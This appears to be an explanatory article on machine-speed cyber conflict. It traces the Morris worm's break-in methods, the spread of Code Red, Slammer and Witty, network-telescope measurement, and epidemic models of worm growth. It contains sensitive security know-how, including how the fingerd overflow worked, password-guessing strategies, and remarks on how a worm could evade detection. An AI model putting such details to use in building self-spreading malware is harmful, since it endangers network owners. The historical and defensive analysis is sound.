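# Machine-speed cyber conflict, from internet worms to autonomous cyber reasoning systems

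## What machine-speed cyber conflict is

Machine-speed cyber conflict is conflict across computer networks in which software carries out the actions, and the exchange ends before a person could understand it and intervene. An attacking program picks targets, breaks in and copies itself. A defending program may detect the intrusion, cut off the affected machines or repair the flaw. People write these programs beforehand, mostly watch during the exchange, and read the logs afterwards.

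The first large case on the internet began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that reached machines across the United States overnight. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. It was slow by later standards, but it is a good first example because it went through every stage of attack and defence, and several teams took the program apart afterwards.

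### One attack, step by step

In 1988 many computers at universities and laboratories ran Unix, a family of operating systems, and a small background program called fingerd. Another computer could send fingerd one line of text naming a user, and fingerd would reply with that person's full name and perhaps a telephone number. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory for the incoming line but never checked the line's length. A longer line overwrote the neighbouring memory, which held the address the computer would jump to when fingerd finished its work.

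That missing check is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do what it should not. Morris's program sent 536 bytes. The surplus bytes replaced the jump address with one that pointed back into the text just received, where Morris had put a few machine instructions that opened a command line for the attacker. The 536-byte string is an **exploit**, input or code that makes use of a vulnerability. The fingerd flaw had no patch on the night of the attack, so security people would now call it a **zero-day**.

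The attacking machine sent 99 lines of source code over this command line. The victim compiled and ran them, and the resulting small program fetched the main program from the attacking machine. The new copy then searched the victim's files for the names of other computers and tried to break into those. A program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help is a **worm**. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who belonged to the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that decompiled this one, prefer to call it a virus in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. Spafford reserves "virus" for code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does, and his usage has the advantage of not relying on a biological analogy.

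Fingerd was one of the worm's four ways into a machine. The worm also passed commands to sendmail, the program that routed mail on most of these machines, through a debugging option that many vendors and administrators had left switched on. It guessed passwords too. Unix kept them in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read, so the worm scrambled likely words and looked for matches. It tried the account name, the same name backwards, a built-in list of 432 words, and then the machine's whole dictionary. Some sites reported that it guessed over half their passwords. Finally, where one machine accepted logins from another without asking for a password, the worm logged in.

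Keith Bostic, a programmer at Berkeley, posted a new version of fingerd with a short fix that limited the length of the input it read. A software change that removes a vulnerability is called a **patch**.

A **botnet** is a set of compromised computers under one operator's control. The Morris worm did not create one, because its copies received no commands after their release. Its code did contain a routine to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything, and Spafford could only guess at the routine's purpose.

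### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Attack and defence together form a cycle, and people and programs have divided its steps unevenly.

| Step | What happens | Who has usually done it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone discovers a vulnerability | People, with programs to help them search |
| Exploit | Someone writes an exploit and uses it on a target | People write it; a program delivers it |
| Spread | The attack moves on to further machines | A program, if it is a worm; otherwise often a person at a keyboard |
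| Detect | The defender notices | Programs raise alerts; people decide what the alerts mean |
| Contain | The defender slows or blocks the spread | Mostly people, though some networks have filters that act by themselves |
| Repair | The defender removes the vulnerability | People write and test the patch; programs often deliver it |

An attacker does the slow human work before releasing a worm, but defenders start theirs only once it is running. Logs from Cornell's mail system show tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October 1988, two weeks before Morris released his worm, when nobody was trying to stop him. An attacker can therefore gain machine speed by automating only the spread. A defender who wants to keep up has to automate at least detection and containment, and trust the automated system enough to let it act.

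### Speed, autonomy and adaptivity

People tend to conflate three properties of such software. **Speed** is how quickly one move follows another, judged against the opponent's reaction time. **Autonomy** is acting without commands. **Adaptivity** is choosing new moves in response to the opponent's actions.

Speed, autonomy and adaptation do not always occur together in practice. Slammer, a 2003 worm, was extremely fast but repeated a single action and never adapted. Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, worked slowly but determined when to act without an operator. The machines that competed in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, adapted by attacking and patching in response to one another.

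The Morris worm was autonomous and, for its day, fast, but it was hardly adaptive. It tried a fixed set of methods, moving to the next when one failed. It compiled itself into a file called "sh" in a scratch directory, and staff at Purdue found that creating a directory of that name there beforehand made the infection fail. The worm had no way around this. Morris had foreseen one countermeasure and programmed a response to it in advance, but the worm could not devise responses of its own. A single fixed obstacle can therefore stop a fast worm that does not adapt, if it is in place in time, but may only delay an adaptive opponent, even a slow one.

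### The night of 2 November 1988

Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin, according to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Cornell's mail logs show the program running there at 5:02 pm Eastern time and infecting a second Cornell machine at 5:04, though it is unclear whether that was the release or a last test. By 6:30 pm it had spread from Pittsburgh to the RAND Corporation. It reached Stanford by 9 pm, Berkeley about an hour later, and Utah before midnight.

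His aim is not entirely clear. The court says that he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, a Cornell commission concluded that he had acted alone but had to speculate about his reasons because he refused to talk to it. The program had no code for destroying data or for stopping itself.

Morris wanted the worm to stay unnoticed, so he had to keep copies from piling up on one machine. According to the Second Circuit, an arriving copy checked whether the machine already had the worm, and stayed only if it did not. But an administrator who knew this could make a clean machine report that it was infected, so Morris had the worm duplicate itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. He expected these checks to be infrequent, and restarts, which most machines went through every week or two, would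 clear away the few extra copies.

He was badly wrong about "seldom". If copies arrive at a machine *r* times an hour and *T* hours pass between restarts, about *rT*/7 extra copies accumulate. One machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts through fingerd between midnight and 7:30 am, all from Cornell, or about 30 an hour. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 extra copies by 7:30 am and over 700 after a week. Many attempts fail, so the true figures would be lower, but the rule could not have prevented a buildup at arrival rates anywhere near that.

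Spafford, working from the decompiled code, instead says that one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others at all. Either rule gives much the same numbers. When two copies did meet, the one that lost the electronic coin toss kept running until it was well into its password guessing. Eichin and Rochlis add that copies which started within 5 to 20 seconds of each other could miss one another, and that on a heavily loaded machine the check could time out, so that both copies stayed. The extra copies added to the load, which made more checks fail. Utah's gateway reached a load average (roughly, the number of processes waiting for a turn) of 100, when under 10 was normal for the hour. Princeton's main machine reached 68 and crashed.

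The overload also exposed the worm, so the defenders of 1988 reacted as early as they did partly because of a bug. Eichin and Rochlis regard the overload as the reason people noticed and fought back. In *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that computer experts it consulted believed a slightly enhanced program could have stayed undetected for weeks.

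### How many machines?

Accounts of the worm usually say that it infected 6,000 computers. The number comes from a television interview at MIT on the evening of 3 November. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 hosts were infected. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts, and some printed "at least 6,000".

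Nobody made an official count. MIT's share, even if right, was a poor guide to other sites. The worm found no susceptible machines at the University of Pennsylvania, but it infected between a third and a half of the 120 or so machines at one centre of the research institute SRI. GAO cites a Harvard researcher who asked users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford puts the share below 5%, which would mean fewer than 3,000. The lower range has the better basis, though the survey wasn't a reliable count either, because it was done by e-mail just after the outbreak had disrupted e-mail.

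### Human time against software time

A staff member on one MIT network saw the worm attempt connections every second or two for hours. The people fighting it needed far longer for each task.

People took anywhere from minutes to most of the night to notice the worm. At Berkeley, two programmers spotted the unusual load soon after it arrived, and by 11:40 pm researchers there knew two of the ways it spread. At MIT's Media Lab, a group saw the strange processes after 10 pm, took them for a local program gone wrong, killed them and went out for dinner. The lab posted a notice about a virus at 3:10 am. Around 4 am, another MIT programmer saw an odd error message and ignored it because he had coursework to finish.

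Assembling people who could understand the worm took longer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was putting a response team together by 2 am, nine hours after the release. MIT began serious decompiling after midnight the following night, and the MIT and Berkeley groups finished on the morning of 4 November.

Bostic sent out the first patch shortly before 6 am on 3 November, about thirteen hours into the outbreak. It closed only the sendmail hole, and that afternoon Purdue found that patched machines had been infected again. A colleague at Berkeley had worked out the fingerd attack at about 8 am, but his message went unread for more than twelve hours. Bostic sent out a fingerd patch that evening, but it arrived corrupted at many sites, and some had no usable version until the next day.

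Much of this delay had to do with the network itself. When administrators heard that the worm travelled through sendmail, many shut down their mail, which cut them off from the instructions for stopping it. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, especially because the worm had other ways in. When Morris saw that the worm was out of hand, he telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 am with three correct steps for blocking it. The message sat at one mail relay for twenty hours and took another six to get from the mailing list to MIT.

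Unix experts ended the outbreak, but they probably did little to limit how far the worm spread. A post-mortem meeting on 8 November credited the quick end almost entirely to informal contacts among these experts, and most sites were clean within about two days. But by GAO's account, the worm had already infected thousands of computers by the early morning of 3 November, about when the first patch appeared. Even on the lower estimates, most of the well-known sites had it by then.

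*Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, the meeting's collected papers, calls for a common set of analysis tools for a "quick response team". After a separate break-in later that month, DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave people somewhere to call but did not much shorten the last step of the cycle. Users told GAO that several vendors still had no patch for the two holes more than a month after the worm. Some vendors preferred to wait for their next software release, which could take six to nine months. One explained that a single fix required about twelve patches for its different machines, and that each patch had to be checked in case it opened a new hole.

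## How Code Red, Slammer and Witty spread

Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Witty (2004) spread by **random scanning**, which means they attacked network addresses picked at random. The Morris worm had instead found its targets in files on the machines it infected. Nearly all random attempts fail, yet Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in only ten minutes.

### Random scanning

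An IPv4 address, the usual kind of internet address, is a 32-digit binary number, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. An infected machine generates an address and sends an attack to it. The attack usually fails because no machine has that address or the machine that has it runs other software. Occasionally the attack reaches a vulnerable machine, which then starts generating and attacking addresses too, while the first machine continues.

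The time an infected machine needs to find a victim depends on how many vulnerable machines exist and how many addresses it tries per second. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines, or one for every 57,000 addresses. Early in the outbreak, an average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it would have found a victim roughly every 14 seconds. Each victim began searching at once, so the infected population should have doubled about every 10 seconds. The same team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a measured **doubling time** (the time the number of infected computers takes to double during early spread) of 8.5 seconds. The two figures are close, and since 75,000 is a minimum, a higher count would lower the 10-second estimate. Growth slows later as more scans reach machines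 that are already infected.

The numbers only look random. A program starts from one number, the seed, and applies a fixed formula to get each next one. Two copies of a worm with the same seed therefore try the same addresses in the same order. Researchers later learned a good deal from mistakes in this part of all three worms' code.

### Watching unused addresses

A **network telescope** is a block of unused addresses that researchers watch for unsolicited traffic. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so almost everything that arrives comes from a misconfigured computer, an attack or a scan. CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, had a telescope of nearly 16.8 million addresses at the time of these worms. That was 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, so a worm that scanned the whole address space evenly would send the telescope about one in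 every 256 of its packets.

A larger telescope detects a scanning machine much sooner on average. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated the delay for a machine that tries 10 random addresses a second, about the pace of Code Red. If the machine makes *r* tries a second and each has probability *p* of landing in the telescope, the first packet arrives after 1/(*rp*) seconds on average. At 10 tries a second, the average delay is 25.6 seconds for a telescope covering 1/256 of the address space, 1.82 hours for one with 65,536 addresses, and more than 19 days for one with 256.

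### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July. It ran 100 scanning threads (strands of a program that run side by side) on each infected machine. Each thread used a fixed seed to generate the list of addresses it probed, so every infected machine worked through the same lists. The worm spread slowly because it mostly probed computers that other copies had already infected or had failed to infect.

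Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that infected machines kept probing the same 23 addresses in the network telescope. They reimplemented the worm's number generator from a disassembled copy, ran it, and got the same 23 addresses. The first three machines to send these probes were not on the list of addresses generated by any of the worm's threads, which suggests that the worm's author had broken into those three separately to start the outbreak.

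At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a second version of Code Red began to spread. It differed from the first only in choosing its seed at random, so each infected machine searched different addresses. By midnight it had infected more than 359,000 machines, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. It would have infected more, but its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and start flooding the White House website with traffic.

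Restarting a computer removed Code Red from memory but left the flaw in place. With so many machines scanning, the worm reinfected some computers while their owners were still installing the patch. Its built-in calendar allowed it to spread again on 1 August, and it reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of that day.

From 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day to see whether the machines there had the patch. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, even though Code Red was widely reported and the date of its return had been predicted. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By 14 August, about two-thirds of the affected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

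One reason may be that many owners didn't know they were running a web server. The number of active infected machines rose around 8 am local time and fell in the evening, when people switched off their computers. Professionally run web servers stay on overnight, so these were probably office desktops that happened to be running the vulnerable software.

### Slammer

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a smaller version of it. Security researcher David Litchfield had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the details became public.

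Slammer searched for targets in the same basic way as Code Red, but about a hundred times faster. Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that web servers use, so it had to open a connection before it could send its attack. To open one, a machine sends a request and waits for the other machine to answer. Most random addresses never answer, so each of Code Red's threads spent most of its time waiting for requests to time out. An infected machine with 100 threads probed about 11 addresses a second, or roughly one address every nine seconds per thread. Network engineers call such a worm latency-limited.

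The SQL Server flaw was reachable through UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send packets without waiting for a reply. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, while Code Red was about 4,000 bytes long. Slammer was bandwidth-limited, meaning that a copy could send itself to one address after another as fast as the machine's network connection allowed. A machine with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could in principle send over 30,000 copies a second, and Moore and colleagues observed one that sent 26,000.

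After about three minutes, the copies were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, or as many scans every 78 seconds as there are IPv4 addresses. Growth then slowed abruptly because infected machines were competing for the same links and some networks had collapsed under the load.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. The calculation that works well for Slammer gives only about 13 minutes for Code Red, assuming 11 probes a second. A typical infected machine may have sent fewer, or many probes may have gone astray. Even so, a doubling time of 37 minutes left people time to respond. If someone had recognised each worm when it had infected 1,000 machines, and it had kept growing at its early rate, Code Red would have taken another five hours to reach its final size and Slammer less than a minute.

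Within an hour of Slammer's release, many sites were blocking the type of packet it used. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal because the packets were easy to recognise and little else of importance used the same port (a number that tells a computer which program should receive a packet). If the worm had used the port for web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. But even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved congestion without limiting the spread. Moore and colleagues conclude that only automatic defences could have limited it. They also point out that Slammer was easy to find because it never stopped scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and some infected machines might never have been found.

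Slammer did its damage through the traffic it sent, and had no code for destroying or stealing anything. A single infected machine could produce more traffic than its site's outgoing link could carry, which cut off every other computer there. The large volume of small packets, each to an address the network equipment hadn't seen before, also crashed routers and switches, probably by exhausting their memory or processing time. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department failed this way.

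Moore and colleagues list cancelled flights, interference with elections, failures of some Bank of America cash machines, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, among the worm's effects. They rely on newspaper and trade press reports for the cash machines and the call centre, so these effects are less certain than the network measurements. The cash machine failures are plausible, since a machine that can't reach its bank can't pay out, whether or not the worm has infected it.

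### Witty

Witty infected far fewer machines. It exploited a flaw in firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), so its victims were people who had tried to protect themselves. eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and the two companies announced it on 18 March, along with corrected versions of the software. The worm began to spread at 8:45 pm Pacific time the next day, a Friday.

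Like Slammer, Witty travelled in single UDP packets and was limited by bandwidth. After every 20,000 packets, it tried to overwrite a random part of one of the machine's disks, then resumed scanning. This eventually crashed the machine, often permanently. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) found that half of the infected machines had become inactive within twelve hours, which they attributed mainly to the crashes. The early worms with mild payloads lasted longer.

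Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to Witty, or one for every 358,000 addresses. Even at the peak, when infected machines were sending an average of 970 packets a second, each would have needed about six minutes to find a victim. The worm still reached most of its victims in 45 minutes. Nicholas Weaver, who studied both worms, said in eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* that Witty could have matched Slammer's speed if it had attacked more widely used software. Before Witty, users of less common products had some reason to think that scanning worms would never find them.

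Shannon and Moore take Witty as proof that relying on users to install patches is not viable. Code Red is weaker evidence, since its victims had more than three weeks to patch and many did nothing for weeks afterwards. Witty's victims had bought security software and had a day to update it. Someone who checked for updates every weekend, which is diligent by most people's standards, would have been too late.

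| | Code Red, second version | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 19 March 2004 (Pacific time) |
| Vulnerable software | Microsoft web server | Microsoft database server | ISS firewalls and monitors |
| Patch available for | 23 days | Months | One day |
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | Over 90% within 10 minutes | Most within 45 minutes |
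| Scans per second from one machine | About 11 | About 4,000 on average, early on | About 970 on average, at the peak |
| Limit on scanning | Waiting for replies | Bandwidth | Bandwidth |
| Built-in harm | Defaced web pages, attack on a website | None | Overwrote parts of disks |

### Where Witty started

The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in Witty's first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore put the chance of random scanning infecting that many so quickly at below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷, assuming each of the 12,000 vulnerable machines could receive packets at only one address. They inferred that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable machines (a **hit list**) or already controlled a set of machines.

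A year later, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) learned much more from the same recordings in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*. Each Witty packet contained parts of several consecutive numbers from the worm's random-number generator, in its destination address, port and length. One packet was enough to work out the generator's exact state, because only one of the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits matched everything in the packet. The researchers could then run the generator forwards or backwards to list the packets that the machine had sent, including those that never reached the telescope. Counting the packets sent between two that the telescope recorded gave the speed of the machine's connection. The worm took its seeds from the time since the machine had last started, so the researchers could also tell when each machine had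 booted.

Researchers found that Witty could never generate about 10% of all addresses and generated another 10% twice as often as it should have. The worm's author had built each address from halves of two successive pseudorandom numbers, which looks more random but leaves gaps.

Unlike the others, one machine sent packets that were all the same length, and the second half of each address it tried repeated the first half. It was evidently running a different program, and Kumar and colleagues identify it as Patient Zero, the machine from which the attacker launched the worm. Its address was in a European internet provider's customer range, and the researchers gave it to the police.

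Kumar and colleagues believe that this machine first attacked a hit list. Of 135 infected machines at one US military installation, 110 showed up in the first ten seconds. All 135 had last restarted 29 days before, perhaps when someone installed the ISS software. If so, whoever wrote the worm knew that these machines ran the software, and probably knew of the flaw before the announcement, because a day is a short time to write a worm this good. They speculate that the attacker was an ISS insider.

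A blog post by Errata Security (2014) gives a more mundane explanation. Some of the vulnerable ISS products were sensors that inspected all traffic on a network link, so a packet to any address behind that link could infect them. A sensor that watched 65,536 addresses was 65,536 times as likely to be infected as an ordinary computer, so the odds of 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷ no longer apply. The base, Fort Huachuca in Arizona, ran the Army's network sensors.

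Errata Security's main evidence against a hit list is leftover data in the worm's packets. Witty padded its packets to random lengths with whatever was in the infected machine's memory, and later copies inherited some of that padding, so it is possible to trace which machine infected which. The attacker's own packets were shorter than any the worm sent, so every machine the attacker infected directly should have added its own padding at the same point. A hit list of a hundred machines would have produced about a hundred variants, but Errata Security found two. It also traced four successive generations of infection within the first third of a second.

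Kumar and colleagues had rejected the sensor explanation because many of the early machines started scanning before any worm packet had gone to the machines' own block of 65,536 addresses. But Errata Security says the Army managed its sensors through Fort Huachuca's addresses while the sensors sat on networks elsewhere. If so, Kumar and colleagues checked the wrong addresses. The sensor explanation also fits Patient Zero's odd scanning pattern, which did not match the address of any known victim but could easily have hit a range that a sensor was watching.

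On this evidence, the sensor explanation seems more likely to me than the hit list, though Errata Security had to guess how much address space the Army's sensors covered. Without the hit list, there is little evidence for an insider beyond how quickly the attacker wrote the worm.

### What telescopes miss

A network telescope records an infected machine only when that machine scans it, so the time of infection stays unknown. The researchers who tracked Slammer could watch only about one address in 16,000, too few to find the first infected machine. An error in Slammer's random number generator also confined each copy to a fraction of all addresses, so many copies never scanned the researchers' blocks.

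Infected machines are also hard to count, because a telescope records addresses, and the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. Many providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one machine can be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red come from two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. A whole office can also share one public address, which makes the count too low. Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, thought this limit was too low, because some machines crashed before they could send much and others sat behind firewalls that blocked their scans.

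Large outbreaks also disrupt the network telescopes used to measure them. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July 2001, close to Code Red's peak, a campus router began to filter out the worm's traffic and cut off the telescope's main recording. During Witty, the 100-megabit-per-second link to CAIDA's telescope filled up after about 13 minutes. Kumar and colleagues calculate that the telescope then lost nearly 30% of the packets sent to it. They compared it with a second telescope of the same size in Wisconsin, using well-connected machines from 900 internet domains. Even after they corrected for the overload, the two telescopes' estimates of how much traffic got through agreed to within 5% for only 29 of the domains. CAIDA's telescope had better connections to universities, and Wisconsin's had better connections to commercial networks.

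A network telescope monitors unused addresses without replying to the traffic it receives, so it records only the opening request of a worm that waits for a reply. CAIDA's telescope therefore could not distinguish Code Red from Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw from 4 August 2001. Code Red II also sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address and the rest to addresses near that of the infected machine. A worm that takes all its targets from a list may never probe an unused address.

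Telescopes have since become smaller, because IPv4 addresses are scarce and their owners want to use them. Degen, Kempen and colleagues report in *Through a Smaller Lens* that CAIDA's telescope has shrunk by 34% in ten years and another large one, run by the network operator Merit, by 96%. CAIDA's now covers about 0.254% of IPv4 and would take about 39 seconds on average, instead of 25.6, to detect a machine scanning 10 addresses a second. The newer address format, IPv6, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, far too many to scan exhaustively. Telescopes there mostly attract scanners that choose their targets from public data.

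## Epidemic models of worms and where they fail

A randomly scanning worm spreads much like a disease in a population where everyone mixes with everyone else, so researchers could describe Code Red and Slammer with equations that epidemiologists had used for decades. The simplest model forecasts a whole outbreak from only the scan rate and the number of vulnerable machines. Its predictions are accurate in the early stage but often poor after that.

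### The logistic model

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) divide vulnerable machines into infected and uninfected ones and assume that an infected machine stays infected. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *a* the share of them that is infected. The **growth rate** *K* is the number of new infections that one infected machine causes per unit of time while nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected.

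At any moment there are *Na* infected machines. Each finds *K* vulnerable machines per unit of time, but a share *a* of those already have the worm, so it causes only *K*(1 − *a*) new infections. Multiplying the two and dividing by *N* gives the rate at which the infected share grows:

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve, where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x* and *T* is the moment when half the vulnerable machines have the worm:

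*a* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*K*(*t* − *T*)))

Early on, 1 − *a* is close to 1, so the infected population grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/*K*, or about 0.69/*K*. Later, 1 − *a* shrinks and the curve flattens.

For random scanning, *K* follows from simple counting. A scan hits one of the *N* vulnerable machines with probability *N*/2³², and an infected machine sends *s* scans a second, so

*K* = *sN*/2³²

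Starting from one machine, the worm takes about ln(*N*)/*K* to infect half the population. A worm with a tenth as many potential victims therefore takes almost ten times as long.

### Testing the model on Slammer and Witty

Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives *K* = 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. With *N* = 75,000, each infected machine must have sent about 4,700 scans a second, and the worm would have gone from one machine to half the population in about 138 seconds.

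| | Logistic model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per second from one machine, early on | About 4,700 | About 4,000 |
| Time to infect 90% | About 165 seconds | Within 10 minutes |
| Highest total scan rate | About 350 million a second | About 55 million a second |

*Inside the Slammer Worm* compares the logistic curve with firewall logs, and the two match closely until the probe rate suddenly levels off. The model has no limit on bandwidth, so the total scan rate it predicts is too high by a factor of six. At 4,700 scans a second each, fewer than 12,000 machines would have produced all 55 million scans a second. Beyond that point, additional infections did not add traffic, so the scan rate no longer showed how many machines had the worm.

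Capping the total scan rate at 55 million scans a second is a small change that corrects the forecast. At that rate, a given address receives a scan every 78 seconds on average, and the worm finds 90% of the remaining machines in about three minutes. The worm took roughly three minutes to reach its full scan rate, so the total is about six minutes, which is consistent with the measured limit of ten minutes.

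Witty is a second test of the model, because it infected too few machines to fill the network in the same way. With about 12,000 vulnerable machines and 970 scans a second, *K* is 0.0027 per second. If the outbreak began with the 110 machines that the telescope recorded in the first ten seconds, the model predicts that Witty would reach half the population in 29 minutes and 90% in 42 minutes. Shannon and Moore found that it reached most of its victims in 45 minutes. If it had started from a single machine, the model predicts that it would have taken almost an hour to infect half of them.

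### Doubling times that are too long

The published doubling times for Slammer and Code Red are probably wrong, and for the same reason. In their first report on Slammer, Moore and colleagues estimate that an infected machine found 7 victims a minute early on, and they equate this rate, *K*, with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a machine finds one victim every 8.6 seconds. This interval, 1/*K*, is the time an exponentially growing population takes to multiply by e, about 2.7. The population doubles in ln 2/*K*, or 5.9 seconds.

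If every infected machine waited exactly 8.6 seconds before each new infection, the infected population would double every 8.6 seconds. With random scanning, it grows faster because some machines find a victim almost at once, and those victims start scanning early.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* fits *K* = 6.7 per minute, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 seconds. At 4,000 scans a second per machine, this would require about 120,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because the 75,000 infected addresses are only a minimum. The good agreement on early scan rates in the table may therefore be partly luck, if a doubling time that is too long offsets a population that is too small.

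For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues fitted *K* = 1.8 per hour to the probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues fitted 1.6 per hour to their telescope data, which gives 26 minutes. The doubling time usually quoted, 37 minutes, is almost exactly 1/*K* for the second fit, so someone probably mistook 1/*K* for the doubling time. If so, a defender who had recognised Code Red at 1,000 infected machines had about three and a half hours, rather than five, before it reached its full size.

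Even the corrected doubling times are about twice the 13 minutes that 11 probes a second would produce. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, the two fits imply only five or six useful probes a second. The time Code Red spent waiting for replies may explain the difference. According to *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), a connection request timed out after 21 seconds. If no address ever answered, 99 threads would try 4.7 addresses a second. Some addresses do answer, which raises the rate a little. The 11 probes may include repeated requests to the same address, though this is a guess.

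### Delays and chance

The logistic equation treats infection as instantaneous and continuous. Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, instead advance the outbreak in steps as long as the worm needs to infect a machine. If *n*ᵢ machines have the worm at step *i*, the next step has

*n*ᵢ₊₁ = (1 − *d* − *p*)*n*ᵢ + [(1 − *p*)^*i* · *N* − *n*ᵢ] · [1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^(*s* · *n*ᵢ)]

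Here *s* is the number of scans per step, *d* is the share of infected machines that owners clean without patching, and *p* is the share of machines they patch. The first bracket after the plus sign is the number of machines that can still be infected, and the last bracket is the probability that at least one of the *s* · *n*ᵢ scans hits a given machine. Two scans that hit the same machine in one step therefore count as one infection.

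A long infection time slows a worm down, but one comparison that Chen and colleagues use to support their model is less convincing. With 10,000 vulnerable machines, an infection rate of five per step and a cleaning rate of one per step, the continuous equation levels off at 8,000 infected machines and theirs at about 4,750. They think the lower figure better explains why most viruses stay rare. But at that cleaning rate, their equation cleans every infected machine after a single step, and most of the gap comes from choosing a step as long as the infection lasts. For Slammer, which infected a machine with one packet, their refinement changes very little.

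Both equations also give a single curve for each worm, but chance strongly affects the spread while few machines are infected. Rohloff and Basar point out that, as a result, worms with similar properties can spread at different rates. When a worm starts from one machine, the standard deviation of the time it takes to infect a given number of machines is about 1.3/*K*. This is about 11 seconds for Slammer if *K* is 6.7 per minute, and more than 40 minutes for Code Red.

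Zou and colleagues simulated Code Red 100 times, and the infected counts never differed between runs by more than 0.227% of the population. But their simulated worm attacked only vulnerable machines, at nearly regular intervals that represented its search through random addresses. This removed most of the chance variation from the early stage of the spread.

### Patching and congestion

In the logistic model, the number of infected machines never falls. But the Code Red scans that reached two networks declined from about 20:00 UTC on 19 July, four hours before the worm's programmed stop. Zou and colleagues explain the decline with a two-factor model, which extends the logistic model to account for people removing machines from the outbreak and the worm's own traffic slowing its spread.

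They track susceptible machines *S*, infectious machines *I*, machines *R* that people cleaned or cut off after infection, and machines *Q* that people protected before infection. *J* = *I* + *R* counts every machine the worm has infected.

- d*S*/d*t* = −*β*(*t*)*SI* − d*Q*/d*t*
- d*R*/d*t* = *γI*
- d*Q*/d*t* = *μSJ*
- *β*(*t*) = *β*₀(1 − *I*/*N*)^*η*

When *γ*, *μ* and *η* are all zero, the model reduces to the logistic model, with *K* = *β*₀*N*. The term *μSJ* makes protection spread like the worm, assuming that people hear of the danger as infections mount. The last line represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set *η* to 3, so when 40% of all vulnerable machines are infectious, each one spreads the worm at about a fifth of its original rate.

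The two-factor curve follows the evening decline, and it also gives a lower estimate of Code Red's earlier spread. Staniford and colleagues concluded from the logistic model that the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable server by about 19:00 UTC, whereas in the two-factor model it had infected roughly 60% by then.

The 60% figure is open to doubt. Zou and colleagues say they chose the model's parameters to match the data, and with four adjustable parameters a good match is not very surprising. The evidence for congestion is mainly reports that some routers crashed or restarted, which doesn't establish a fivefold slowdown.

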